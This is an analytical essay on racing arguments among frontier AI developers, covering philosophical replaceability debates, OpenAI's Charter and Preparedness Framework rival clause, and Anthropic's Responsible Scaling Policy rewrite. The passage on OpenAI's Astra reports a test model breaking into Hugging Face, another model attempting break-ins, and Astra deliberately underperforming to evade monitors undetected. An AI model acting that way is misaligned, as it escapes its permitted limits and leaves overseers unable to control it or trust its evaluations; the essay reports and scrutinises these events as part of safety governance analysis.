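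Anthropic does claim to influence its competitors in another way. Amodei hopes to start a "race to the top", in which the company's safety commitments put pressure on others to match them, and Perrigo notes that OpenAI and Google DeepMind released similar policies. If Anthropic expects rivals to respond to its safety commitments, it can hardly assume that they won't respond to its speed. It could argue that its good influence outweighs the bad, but it would then have to weigh the two rather than assume that it has no effect on rivals.

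### How one developer speeds up another

The simplest way a company can affect its rivals is by proving that something works. Amodei recalled that in 2022 a couple of other companies could also see how powerful the models were, so their researchers probably learned little from ChatGPT about what was possible. But ChatGPT also proved that the public wanted a chatbot, which seems to be what alarmed Google. A company can withhold this kind of proof by keeping its model private, as Anthropic did, but only until somebody else releases one.

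Competitors also copy methods. In 2019 several of Anthropic's future founders worked out scaling laws, which showed that models improve predictably with more data and computing power. They then led the training of GPT-3, one of OpenAI's early large language models. As Amodei told Perrigo, the technology has simple components and "anyone can build it if they have enough money". Copying can also make a race look closer than it is because, as Saunders points out, a competitor that got close behind the leader by copying may be unable to overtake. The leader then has less reason to hurry, and the follower will benefit from some of the leader's extra speed anyway.

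Success by one company draws money to the others. ChatGPT set off a frenzy of investment, and by mid-2024 Anthropic, which had held back Claude, had raised more than $7 billion from investors including Amazon and Google. Amodei put the cost of training Claude 3 at between $30 million and $300 million, and expected frontier models to cost about $1 billion in 2024 and the next generation to approach $10 billion. Companies are under pressure to produce impressive results so that they can raise such sums. Fortune judged that OpenAI could not risk slowing down in late 2025 because it was counting on raising another $100 billion.

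A developer can keep its papers and models secret, but employees who leave take much of what they know with them. Anthropic's founders had learned at OpenAI how to build large models, and seven more of OpenAI's staff soon followed them. By the end of 2025, dozens of OpenAI's top researchers had left for Meta or for Thinking Machines, a startup run by OpenAI's former chief technology officer.

None of this measures the effect on rivals, which surely varies with the step. A secret improvement in safety testing may not affect competitors, while a public release that beats every other model could affect them through all of these channels. Assuming no effect is reasonable for some steps, but the evidence since 2022 makes it a poor default for a frontier developer.

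### Would a pause by one company slow the others?

In June 2026, Marina Favaro and Jack Clark warned in Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* that AI development might be approaching recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems without human guidance. They thought that slowing down to gain time would probably be good, if it could be done effectively. But they wrote that a pause by a single lab "would change who the front-runner is" without creating the wider deliberation they thought was missing.

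In their essay, Favaro and Clark wanted the world to have the option of a pause, and they expected Anthropic to join one if other developers at or near the frontier also stopped and everyone could verify it. They worried that someone might train a model in secret and take the lead while others paused, since a training run is far easier to hide than a missile silo. Fortune (2026) put this more strongly, reporting that Anthropic, valued at almost $1 trillion and preparing to sell shares to the public, was urging an industrywide pause.

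Their argument is mainly about who leads, not how fast the others go. If the leading company is three months ahead of the next one and stops, the second company will have the best system in the world, and that system will be three months less advanced than the leader's would have been. Any competitor that had been copying the leader also loses a source of ideas. But customers, investors and frustrated researchers may move to companies that are still racing, which would speed them up. If the company that stops was never in front, its stopping may hardly affect the frontier.

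So a pause by the leader alone might gain a few months, which is also what Amodei thinks Anthropic gained in 2022. Favaro and Clark wrote that such a pause "accomplishes much less" than a joint one, which is a weaker claim than that it accomplishes nothing. Lawfare agrees that a single lab's pause would accomplish little, but this is not independent evidence because it cites Anthropic's own sentence.

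A delay of a few months may also matter more now than it did in 2022. Anthropic regularly asks its models to speed up the code that trains a small AI model. In May 2025 Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast on average, and by April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. If development as a whole is accelerating, a three-month delay now holds back far more progress than it did in 2022. Falling behind would also be a greater disadvantage for a careful company.

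Even if stopping would not slow anyone else, a racing argument for continuing works only if some rival is worse. Favaro and Clark describe such rivals when they warn that a slowdown could let "the least cautious actors" catch up. The argument then depends on how much worse those actors would be, which Favaro and Clark do not estimate.

### Four labs that do not influence one another

Suppose four AI labs each start with a 25% chance of winning. Each can take a step that adds 1 percentage point to the risk of catastrophe, raises its own chance of winning by 6 points, and lowers each rival's chance by 2 points. Each lab believes that catastrophe is 25 points more likely if a rival wins than if the lab itself wins. They decide at the same time and in secret, so no lab's decision can influence another's.

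The table shows how the outcomes look to one of them, Lab A.

| Who takes the step | Lab A's chance of winning | Risk from the steps | Total change in risk, as Lab A sees it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 25% | 0 | 0 |
| Only Lab A | 31% | +1 | −0.5 |
| Only the other three | 19% | +3 | +4.5 |
| All four | 25% | +4 | +4 |

If the other labs hold back, Lab A thinks that acting reduces the total risk by half a point, because its better chance of winning removes 1.5 points and the step adds only 1. If the others act, Lab A thinks the risk rises by 4 points if it also acts and by 4.5 if it holds back. The other labs reason in the same way, so all four act. Their chances of winning return to 25%, and the risk has risen by 4 points. Game theorists call this an equilibrium, because no lab thinks it can reduce the risk by changing only its own decision.

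Every lab is right that it does not influence the others, and every lab would prefer that all four had held back. The problem arises even if none of them is selfish or careless, because their beliefs about one another's safety cannot all be correct. If the four are equally safe, it makes no difference who wins, and each step only adds a point of risk. If one lab is much safer, its reasoning may be sound, but the other three are mistaken.

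A lab knows that its rivals also consider themselves the safe ones, and that most of them must be wrong. Before it decides, it should therefore trust its own flattering opinion less, unless it has evidence that outsiders could check. In this example, lowering its estimate of the difference between winners from 25 points to below about 17 would be enough to make the step no longer worthwhile.

### George and the chemical weapons laboratory

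Philosophers have argued for decades about people who say that somebody else will do the harm if they don't. The best-known case comes from the philosopher Bernard Williams. George, a young chemist in poor health, cannot find work, and the strain on his family is hurting his small children. An older colleague can get him a job in a laboratory that researches chemical warfare. When George says he objects to chemical weapons, the colleague answers that the laboratory will carry on without George, and that the job will go to another chemist who doesn't share his objections and will probably pursue the research more eagerly.

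A utilitarian judges actions by the total good or harm they bring about. In *Against Utilitarianism*, Williams wrote that a utilitarian will tell George to take the job, because his family will be better off and the research will go more slowly. Williams found it hard to believe this was right. He thought utilitarianism leaves out the idea that each of us is specially responsible for what we do, rather than for what other people do. He connected this with integrity, since George would have to spend his working life on something he opposes because of what a stranger would do in his place.

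The colleague's argument resembles a racing argument, with George as Alice and the keener chemist as Bob. But George does good in the job only because he will work more slowly than the other chemist would. A careful AI developer that wants to stay at the frontier has to work about as fast as its competitors, so it must offer some other benefit, such as better safety research or more responsible decisions about what to release.

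Williams doubted that George's example would influence others, because George is not a public figure. Frontier developers do get public attention. A single resignation from Anthropic in September 2026 made national news, and every competitor would hear about a decision by the company's leaders.

### Glover's reply

Jonathan Glover, another British philosopher, argued that consequences are what matter, but he thought people usually count them badly. In his 1975 essay *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It* (published in Polish as *Nie ma znaczenia, czy postąpię tak czy inaczej*, Glover 2003), he distinguishes the excuse that one's contribution is tiny from the excuse that someone else would make it anyway.

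Glover answers the excuse that a contribution is tiny by imagining a village where 100 people are each about to eat a plate of 100 beans. A hundred armed bandits arrive, and each steals one villager's lunch. They begin to have moral doubts, so the next week each bandit takes a single bean from every plate. Each leaves with a clear conscience because nobody would notice the loss of one bean, but the villagers go just as hungry as before. Glover concludes that when many small acts add up to a noticeable harm, each person is responsible for a share of it. By this principle, a lab that brings dangerous AI forward by a few days cannot dismiss those days as too few to matter.

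He distinguishes such cases from elections, where one vote changes nothing unless it decides the result. Coming first in an AI race is like winning an election, in that a lab's extra effort may make no difference to who wins. Extra risk is more like the beans, because each addition counts whoever wins.

Glover found it harder to answer the scientist who says that someone else will take the weapons job anyway. He advises looking at the side effects of taking it. The scientist could be doing useful research elsewhere. Refusing on principle might make weapons work less respectable among colleagues, and it leaves the scientist free to campaign against the research without looking like a hypocrite. Someone who takes the job in order to do it slowly has to deceive an employer every day, and the habit may spread. Glover also describes spirals, in which each person's choice makes the next person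 more likely to choose the same way, so an apparently pointless act can have large effects. The scramble after ChatGPT looks much like such a spiral.

Glover admitted that one can construct cases in which side effects favour taking the job, and he would then accept that conclusion. Pomona College's *Making No Difference* (2021) summarises his position as the view that an act isn't wrong if it truly makes no difference. He thought that people who refuse whatever the consequences may be keeping their hands clean in a way that leaves others worse off, though he admired the character behind their refusal.

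### Harm that a group does together

Derek Parfit thought this was too lenient. In one case in Parfit (1984), X and Y shoot a man at the same moment, and either shot alone would have killed him. Neither shot makes a difference, since the man would have died anyway. If only the effects of each act mattered, neither of them would have done wrong, which is absurd. Parfit argues that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm someone, even if it harms nobody by itself.

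This principle matters when two labs are about to release equally dangerous systems in the same week. Each can say that the world would be no safer if it held back. On Parfit's view, both are at fault, because together they create a danger that neither would excuse if it had acted alone. We don't need the principle to condemn the steps in the four-lab example, because each of those adds a point of risk by itself.

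He also held that doing the best you can on your own may not be enough. In his view, you should also ask whether you belong to a group that could do better together, and persuade the others if you can. Each of the four labs made the best choice it could, given its beliefs, but none tried to reach an agreement that all four would have preferred.

### The best case for the replaceable actor

An actor first has to show that it is replaceable. Kuhn observes in *Replaceability arguments are overblown* that many growing firms hire every qualified person they can find, so a new employee adds to the staff without displacing anyone. AI companies in a boom probably hire this way. Anthropic grew from roughly 50 people to around 500 in two years, and an excellent engineer who turned it down may well have left it with one fewer engineer.

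Being partly replaceable makes the harm a person does smaller than it looks, but does not remove it. 80,000 Hours' *‘Replaceability’ isn’t as important as you might think (or we’ve suggested)* (2015) corrects readers who had used the charity's earlier career advice to dismiss the direct harm of a job altogether. If Anthropic had released Claude in the summer of 2022, it could fairly have said that someone else was about to release a chatbot. It would not have been responsible for the whole race that followed, but it might have been responsible for starting it three months early.

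The actor also has to apply the same reasoning to harms and benefits. If a competitor would soon have built the same model, it might also have done the same safety research on it. A company that claims its rivals would have caused the same harm but not done the same good needs to explain why. George can, because the other chemist would do the same job with more enthusiasm.

Suppose an actor passes both tests, so that its refusal would prevent nothing and its replacement would be worse. The strongest defence of such an actor comes from another of Parfit's cases. X tricks a man into drinking a poison that will kill him painfully within minutes. Y can save someone else's life, but only by killing the poisoned man at once and without pain. Parfit thinks Y should do it. The people who together harm the man are the smallest group who would have spared him by choosing differently. Here that group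 is X alone, because Y would not have killed the man if X had not poisoned him.

An AI developer could likewise argue that a reckless competitor creates the danger and that the developer is only making the best of it. But this defence works only if the developer would stop once the competitor did. If it would carry on anyway, for the revenue or the prestige, the world is safe only if both stop, and both create the danger. The defence requires a commitment like the one Favaro and Clark described, to pause if others verifiably do. That commitment would have to hold even when stopping was expensive, and Anthropic's later policy on competitors gives some indication of how firm it is.

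Two developers cannot both use this defence against each other. If each would really stop when it saw the other stop, either could end the race by stopping first, so neither can truthfully say that its stopping would change nothing. Unless a third company would carry on regardless, they keep going because they cannot see or do not believe each other. On Parfit's principle, each then ought to try to persuade the other before taking another risky step.

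## OpenAI: from its founding argument to safety rules that adjust to rivals

Sam Altman used something close to a racing argument when he proposed OpenAI in 2015. In 2018 OpenAI promised to stop racing in some circumstances, but in 2025 it adopted a rule that lets it relax its safeguards if a rival is careless.

### The founding emails

On 25 May 2015 Altman, who then ran the startup investor Y Combinator, emailed Elon Musk that he had been wondering whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI, and thought the answer was "almost definitely not". If AI was coming anyway, he wrote, "it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first", and he asked whether Y Combinator should start a "Manhattan Project for AI". The email came out in Musk's lawsuit against Altman. *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* collects it with others from the case and from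 OpenAI's blog.

Altman's reasoning lacks some parts of a racing argument. He claimed that another winner would be better than Google, but he did not say why or by how much, and he did not weigh this against any harm a new competitor might do. His question about stopping AI suggests that he saw a danger in AI.

Altman explained his reasons further in June. The new lab would try to create the first general AI and use it for "individual empowerment", with safety as a "first-class requirement". A foundation would own the technology, and five people would decide how to use it where the right use wasn't obvious. Altman suggested himself, Musk, Bill Gates, Pierre Omidyar of eBay and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. Musk replied, "Agree on all". On this argument, the lab would be a better winner than Google because it would spread the benefits. But the plan fit poorly with spreading power,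 because it left the hardest decisions to five wealthy men from the technology industry.

In a November 2015 email that OpenAI later published, Altman told Musk that the company's bylaws would require the board's consent before anyone released technology that might compromise the safety of humanity. He did not suggest that the rule should depend on what competitors were doing.

Musk was more worried about the rival, Google's AI lab DeepMind. In February 2016 he wrote that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and that its victory would be "really bad news" because of its "one mind to rule the world philosophy". He guessed that its chance of success would probably pass 10% within two or three years, and added that it was "far better to overestimate than underestimate competitors". Groves had treated Germany in much the same way. Musk was urging harder recruitment at the time, and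 overestimating a rival does little damage if that is the only response. It becomes dangerous when it leads people to take more risk with the technology.

On the day OpenAI was announced, before the public had heard of it, Altman told Musk that its rival DeepMind was about to make everyone at the new lab "massive counteroffers". The day after the launch, OpenAI raised each founding employee's salary by $100,000. Greg Brockman, another founder, had hoped that OpenAI would enter the field as a neutral group and turn the discussion towards "humanity winning" rather than any one company winning. Three months later, Musk told him that they would either get the best people in the world or "get whipped by Deepmind".

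Openness was part of OpenAI's claim to be a better winner, but its founders regarded it as temporary. In January 2016 a correspondent warned Musk that giving AI research away might increase the risk to the world. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist for many years, replied that sharing everything was right for now, partly because it helped recruitment. He expected OpenAI to become less open as it got closer to building AI. He thought that everyone should benefit from the finished technology, but that OpenAI did not have to share the science.

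### The promise to stop competing

In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI worried that late-stage AGI development might become "a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions". It therefore promised to stop competing with and start assisting any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI before OpenAI did. The two sides would agree the details case by case, but a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

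This promise is an exit condition, and it follows naturally from the racing argument, which gives OpenAI no reason to beat a project as careful as itself. But keeping it would be very expensive for a developer that also wants the revenue.

The promise has large gaps, however. It applies only to a careful rival that is ahead of OpenAI, and OpenAI decides who counts as careful. OpenAI could go on racing against a careless one. As in the example of the four labs, a company that considers itself the safest will rarely find a competitor that qualifies. The Charter also describes only what a typical trigger "might be". And it commits OpenAI to staying at "the cutting edge of AI capabilities", on the grounds that advocacy alone would not give it enough influence, so OpenAI has a standing reason to avoid falling behind and having to step aside.

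OpenAI appears never to have acted on the promise. The closest episode came in November 2023, when OpenAI's board fired Altman and the company then discussed merging with Anthropic. Drew, in *An OpenAI Founder Discusses Anthropic Merger Talks, Internal Beefs in Deposition*, reports Sutskever's testimony that Anthropic at first expressed "excitement" about the merger. It would have ended the competition between the two companies, but the talks arose from a leadership crisis, and OpenAI had not announced that Anthropic was close to AGI. Saunders, who resigned from OpenAI three months later, thought the promise seemed mostly unrealistic.

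OpenAI used to present the promise as a strength. *Planning for AGI and beyond* listed it, along with the cap on shareholders' returns, as part of a structure meant to align the company's incentives with a good outcome. The promise is missing from *Our principles* (Altman, 2026), published in April 2026. Desmarais (2026), in *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here’s what’s changing*, took this to mean that OpenAI would no longer step aside. That may turn out to be right, but OpenAI had not withdrawn the Charter, which was still on its website in June with the promise intact. Altman wrote that the company would be transparent about when, how and why its principles change, but he did not say whether the new principles replace the old promise.

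He did write that he expects periods when OpenAI will need to work with governments, international agencies and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems "before proceeding further with our work". This is broader than the Charter's promise in one respect, because it applies even if no rival is ahead. But he doesn't say what would trigger this cooperation, and he states only an expectation, which is weaker than a commitment.

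Altman also changed his answer about who should win. In an April 2026 blog post that Desmarais quotes, he compared AGI to a "ring of power" and wrote that the only solution was "for no one to have the ring". If nobody should win, OpenAI can hardly justify a risk by arguing that its own victory would be good. It could still argue that it has to stay near the front to put the technology in everybody's hands, which is an argument for racing in the looser sense of "winning".

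### The executive's question

OpenAI adopted its first Preparedness Framework in December 2023. The framework set out how the company would measure dangerous abilities in its models. Its highest rating, Critical, covered systems that could endanger humanity as a whole, such as a model capable of recursive self-improvement or one that could find and exploit flaws in all software.

Saunders was at OpenAI while it discussed the draft. He thought much of it was useful, but was disturbed that the draft did not say whether OpenAI would release a system it knew to be Critical. As Saunders remembers it, a senior executive asked whether people couldn't imagine a situation where they would want to deploy such a system. Saunders took this to mean that OpenAI should be free to put the world at risk if it thought that was right. He traces his principles for high-risk decisions and races to that question.

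He gives the question from memory and does not name the executive, who may only have been testing the rule. The question is also fair for anyone who accepts racing arguments, since releasing first could look like the lesser evil if a much worse rival were about to release an equally dangerous system. But a flat rule is useful because a company in a race has a strong incentive to find such exceptions, and so is poorly placed to judge when one has arisen.

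Saunders and several colleagues argued for a commitment not to release High or Critical systems unless OpenAI could reduce the risk, and the company adopted one. He gives OpenAI some credit for this, but he remained uncomfortable that the chief executive would be the main judge of whether a system was safe enough. An internal Safety Advisory Group would advise, but the chief executive could override it, and the framework did not make clear whether anyone outside the company would have a say.

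OpenAI's treatment of departing staff made this arrangement look even weaker. Employees who left were given agreements that could strip them of millions of dollars in vested shares if they criticised the company. Saunders pointed out that OpenAI could have fired a dissenting member of the advisory group and then used such an agreement to stop them from warning the public or the government. OpenAI took steps to undo the agreements after they became public and it faced pressure from inside and outside the company. By August 2024, many or all of the people who had spoken up against releasing Critical systems had left.

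### The rival clause of April 2025

The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks three kinds of ability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A High rating means a model significantly increases existing risks of severe harm, which OpenAI defines as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A Critical rating means the model could create a new kind of threat. High models need adequate safeguards before release, and Critical models also need them during development.

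OpenAI added an exception under the heading "Marginal risk". If another frontier developer builds or releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may adjust the level of safeguards it requires of itself in that area. The framework's commitments therefore depend on what competitors do. OpenAI's announcement, *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), lists four conditions for using the exception.

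OpenAI must "rigorously confirm" that the risk has actually changed. It makes this judgement itself, and the judgement is easier if the rival has released its model, because OpenAI and many others can then test how readily it helps with an attack. The framework also covers systems that a rival has developed but not released. For those, OpenAI might have to guess from its own progress, as Compton did about Germany. The clause does not specify what evidence would be enough.

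OpenAI must also assess that the change would not "meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm". Suppose a rival's model helps with 50% of requests to plan a cyberattack, while OpenAI's helps with 5%. If OpenAI relaxed its safeguards until its model helped with 40%, most attackers would still prefer the rival's, and the number of attacks might hardly change. But if the rival later fixed its model, attackers would have reason to switch to OpenAI's. The clause doesn't require OpenAI to restore its old safeguards when that happens.

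This reasoning is much weaker for a model that might do harm on its own initiative, because one company's badly controlled model adds to the risk from another's. An honest assessment should therefore seldom allow OpenAI to relax its protection against misaligned models. But OpenAI carries out the assessment itself and does not define a "meaningful" increase.

The company must publicly acknowledge any adjustment. This is the easiest condition for outsiders to enforce once they suspect a change, but they may be unable to detect one that OpenAI hasn't announced. OpenAI's announcement of the framework implies that the company would acknowledge an adjustment before making it, but the framework sets no notice period for objections.

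Finally, OpenAI must keep its safeguards "more protective" than the other developer's and share information to support this claim, which would at least give outsiders something to examine. Comparing two companies' safeguards is difficult, however, because one may refuse dangerous requests more often while the other is better at catching the users who make them. The condition also sets no minimum. If every developer obeyed the same clause, none would fall below the most careless company, but all could end up only slightly above it.

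The clause doesn't require anyone outside OpenAI to check any of this. Under the overall framework, the Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, OpenAI's leadership decides, and a board committee oversees the decisions. The company may bring in independent experts or testers, but mostly when it judges that they are needed. This is still roughly the arrangement that worried Saunders in 2023.

### The case for the clause and the case against it

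*OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025), Fortune's article on the change, reported criticism of the clause and named Max Tegmark as a critic. Tegmark is president of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on existential risks. The clause is open to serious objections. One careless developer is enough to trigger it, however small that developer's market share. It may also make a joint standard harder to keep, since a company tempted to cut corners knows that OpenAI might follow.

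OpenAI argues that a rival's carelessness raises the risk to the world whatever OpenAI does, and so limits how much OpenAI's own safeguards can achieve. Safeguards also block some legitimate users along with the dangerous ones, which is harder to justify if they no longer prevent much harm. OpenAI wrote that it would stay more protective than the rival "in order to avoid a race to the bottom on safety". Stating exceptions in advance also has some merit. A company that promised to make no exceptions might break that promise under pressure, without giving the public an explanation or setting any conditions.

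The clause is closer to the excuse Glover examined, that someone else will do the harm anyway, than to a racing argument, because it does not require OpenAI to believe that its winning would be better for the world. But competition explains why OpenAI would want the exception. A company with no rivals would lose less by keeping an expensive safeguard that had stopped doing much good.

A less conspicuous part of the framework may matter more. When the Safety Advisory Group decides whether any new model's safeguards are sufficient, it considers, among other things, the "baseline risk from other deployments", meaning similarly capable models that other companies have released and the safeguards on them. A rival's careless release could therefore influence an ordinary decision about OpenAI's safeguards. OpenAI would not then have to announce an adjustment or show that it was still more protective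 than the rival. It would publish some information about its safeguards, as it does for any High model, but readers might not learn how much the rival's release had affected the decision.

### A Critical model under the old rules

In May 2026 OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet its legal obligations in California and the European Union. The framework has no rival clause, and it commits the company not to deploy a model whose remaining risk is above an acceptable level. This may limit OpenAI's use of the exception, although the company largely determines what is acceptable. The new framework did not replace the Preparedness Framework, which OpenAI (2026) described as still "the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks.

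On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out a Critical rating under the framework for Astra, a model it was developing. A different unreleased OpenAI model had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test. In *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, Constantin (2026) reported that OpenAI had not been monitoring that model because it had underestimated what the model could do.

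OpenAI delayed some training and said it would revise the framework. On 1 September, it confirmed Astra's Critical rating in *Path to Astra* (2026). Given the right tools, the model could find unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them across many well-protected systems, without a person guiding each step. OpenAI released the model as GPT-6 Astra two days later.

The 2025 framework seems to have been the version in force. OpenAI linked to it from the September post, and wrote in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* on 28 September that it was still working on a framework to codify its newer practices. So the rival clause apparently survived at least until Astra's release. In 2025 OpenAI had written that it expected to update the framework again before any of its models became Critical, though it did not commit to doing so. The update would have been most useful before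 Astra, when the company could have decided what a Critical model needed without a finished one waiting for release.

OpenAI does not appear to have invoked the rival clause for Astra or any other model. Doing so would have required a public statement, and OpenAI justified Astra's release on the ordinary ground that its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. The September post does not mention competitors' safeguards. OpenAI in effect answered the executive's 2023 question by deploying a system it rated Critical. Whether it kept the commitment Saunders and his colleagues had won depends on whether the safeguards reduced the danger enough.

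The evidence on that is mixed. Astra refused 91.5% of requests meant to trick it into giving forbidden cyber help, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. In tests modelled on the Hugging Face incident, Sol tried to break into surrounding systems 56% of the time and Astra never did. OpenAI also limited access to Astra's most advanced cyber abilities. But OpenAI acknowledged in its *Safety overview* (2026) that Astra was harder to monitor than Sol, because it was less likely to reveal incriminating information in its written reasoning. When testers pushed it to evade OpenAI's monitors, it could deliberately underperform without being detected. OpenAI ran these tests itself and decided that the results were good enough.

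Keeping Astra's safeguards also has drawbacks for OpenAI. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI estimated that its new monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored, and expected the checks on Astra to interrupt some legitimate users. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), OpenAI has since argued that a lab holding back alone can lose ground. If a competitor released an equally capable model without such checks, the rival clause would give OpenAI a way to drop some of its own. A competitor with a similar clause could also use it in response to Astra if it judged OpenAI's safeguards weaker than its own.

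## Anthropic's scaling policy: from a promise to pause to promises that depend on competitors

In October 2024, six months before OpenAI adopted its rival clause, Anthropic added a similar exception in a footnote to its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary set of rules for managing catastrophic risk. Many people still thought the policy bound the company whatever its rivals did. In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote the policy so that its strictest promises apply only if its competitors are behind or are taking similar care.

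### The promise of 2023

Anthropic published the first version of its scaling policy in September 2023. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) describes the policy as a public promise not to train or release models that could cause a catastrophe unless safeguards kept the risks at an acceptable level. Under the policy, if a model reached a certain level of ability, such as being able to help people make biological weapons, Anthropic needed a matching set of safeguards, which it called an AI Safety Level. If the safeguards weren't ready in time, Anthropic would pause development and deployment.

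Anthropic (2026) says the rules led it to develop better filters against requests for help with chemical and biological weapons. It needed these filters for its third safety level and switched them on in May 2025. But it had left the fourth level and those above it largely undefined, so nobody could tell exactly what it would have to do before building much more capable models.

*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI, traces the history of the exception. In 2023 Anthropic allowed itself to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", for example if a clearly bad actor was about to cause a global catastrophe and AI could help to stop it. The October 2024 version was much broader. If another developer had passed one of Anthropic's capability thresholds without equivalent safeguards, or was about to, Anthropic might lower its own safeguards.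 If it did, it would also press the US government to regulate the danger. From then on, the promise to pause depended on competitors, although Anthropic's summary of the policy still didn't mention them.

### Why Anthropic dropped the promise

Version 3.0 took effect on 24 February 2026. In Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), the company explained that it was responding to a collective action problem, meaning a situation in which no single party can get a good outcome by acting alone. Its argument has four steps:

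1. The overall risk of catastrophe depends on what all the developers do.
2. If one developer pauses to add safeguards while others carry on without them, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace.
3. The developer that paused loses its ability to do safety research and to benefit the public.
4. The pause could therefore leave the world less safe than if the careful developer had kept going.

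This is a racing argument. Anthropic is Alice, and Action X is to keep training and releasing models whose risks it has not reduced to the level it once promised. Anthropic justifies X by what would happen if less careful companies took the lead instead.

The second step holds only if the least careful developer is also one of the fastest. If the next-fastest company were about as careful as Anthropic, a pause would mainly slow frontier AI development a little.

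Anthropic kept doing safety research after it held back Claude in 2022, which gives some reason to doubt the third step. A pause now might hurt the company far more, but it would still have its existing models to study. It would no longer be able to study the newest ones, and in time it might lose the revenue and staff that its research depends on, so the length of the pause matters a great deal. Anthropic doesn't discuss how long a pause would have to last to do this damage.

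The argument also leaves out how Anthropic's continued development affects its rivals, and covers only what they would do if Anthropic stopped. Amodei (2026) acknowledges this drawback in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, writing that a leading company can pull others towards better practices more strongly, "but being ahead also accelerates the field".

Anthropic's argument is based on a forecast that careful developers may stop while reckless ones continue. Anthropic wrote that this situation "has not yet arisen" but thought it likely enough to prepare for, and it kept that sentence when it revised the policy in July. Changing the rule before a crisis had some merit, because a company that first raised its objections during a pause would be harder to believe. But Anthropic also gave up the promise before it had found out how much it would lose by keeping it.

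Some of Anthropic's other reasons had little to do with competitors. The company had expected its capability thresholds to show clearly when a model had become dangerous, but found that models could pass most of the quick tests for biological knowledge and still not be proven high-risk. By the time longer studies ended, more powerful models were available. Some safeguards may also be beyond any one company. The research organisation RAND has described a security standard, SL5, that should withstand the most capable state hackers, but judges it "currently not possible". Under a strict promise, a developer that needed such security would have to stop until governments helped, even if it had no rivals.

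As Williams and Freund explain, the old policy also gave Anthropic an incentive to find that a model fell short of a danger threshold, because crossing one could force the company to add very expensive safeguards or to pause. One threshold was the ability to do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic. If a model crossed it, Anthropic would have had to make a written case that it had dealt with the risk of the model pursuing goals of its own. On 10 February 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross this threshold, but added that it was getting harder to be confident of such judgements. Two weeks later, version 3.0 of the policy replaced the threshold with a higher one. Anthropic had by then published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6 anyway, so it wasn't simply avoiding the work of writing a case.

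### What the rewrite changed when nobody knows much about rivals

Anthropic now keeps two lists. The first contains the safeguards it plans to maintain whatever others do, such as its existing protections against chemical and biological weapons. The second contains recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic thinks these would keep the risk of catastrophe reliably low, but says it "cannot commit" to following them alone. At several capability levels, it recommends that each developer provide a "strong argument" that its systems will not cause a catastrophe. Security good enough to stop most state hackers, which Anthropic promised under its old policy, is now one of the industry recommendations.

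Both the old policy and the new one depend on competitors, but Williams and Freund point out that the starting point has changed. Under the old policy, Anthropic began with strict safeguards and could relax them if rivals were careless. Now it begins with weaker safeguards and strengthens them if rivals are careful or far behind.

The old and new policies lead to different results only when Anthropic doesn't know exactly what its competitors are doing, which is probably most of the time. If Anthropic couldn't tell whether its rivals were careless, the old policy required it to keep its safeguards, while the new one allows it to go on without them. Anthropic concedes in the new policy that it will often lack the information to tell whether a commitment applies and will have to use its judgement.

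### When a model counts as "highly capable"

The commitments about competitors are in Appendix A of the policy. Two of the three apply only to "highly capable" models, and Anthropic has changed the definition of that term more than once. In February it meant a model that could compress two years of AI progress at the 2018 to 2024 pace into one year. Readers could take this to mean that researchers had become twice as productive, so in April Anthropic explained that "progress" meant progress in what AI systems can do.

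Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since 8 July, the threshold is crossed if models become able to replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. It is also crossed if the company observes or expects a doubling of the rate of AI progress that is plausibly due in large part to automated research and seems likely to lead to even faster progress.

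Making two years' progress in one is a high bar, because gains in AI multiply. In Anthropic's example, developers in a normal year use three times as much computing power and their methods become three times as efficient, so the effective scale of training grows 9-fold. Fitting two such years into one would take 81-fold growth (9 × 9). The baseline raises the bar further, because it is the fastest rate of progress Anthropic has seen over at least three generations of models without much help from AI.

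Under the July version, the threshold also would not apply if AI tools made research far faster than it would otherwise be, but other growing obstacles kept the overall pace of progress steady. This could well happen. Anthropic wants the threshold to mark the start of dramatic recursive self-improvement, and admits that this has been difficult to define.

### Three commitments that depend on competitors

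The commitments have been the same since February.

| Commitment | What triggers it | What Anthropic must do | When it lapses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic in the lead | Anthropic has a highly capable model or is about to, and has clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon | Require a strong argument that it has contained the risk of catastrophe, and delay development and deployment as needed | When Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead |
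| Competitors have strong safety measures | Strong evidence that every competitor with a highly capable model, or about to have one, can make a strong argument that it has contained the risk | Match or exceed these competitors' overall reduction of risk, and delay as needed | No stated end, but one careless competitor is enough to undo the trigger |
| General upleveling | Strong evidence that a competitor has a significantly better safeguard, which Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match or exceed it, but not necessarily delay | No stated end |

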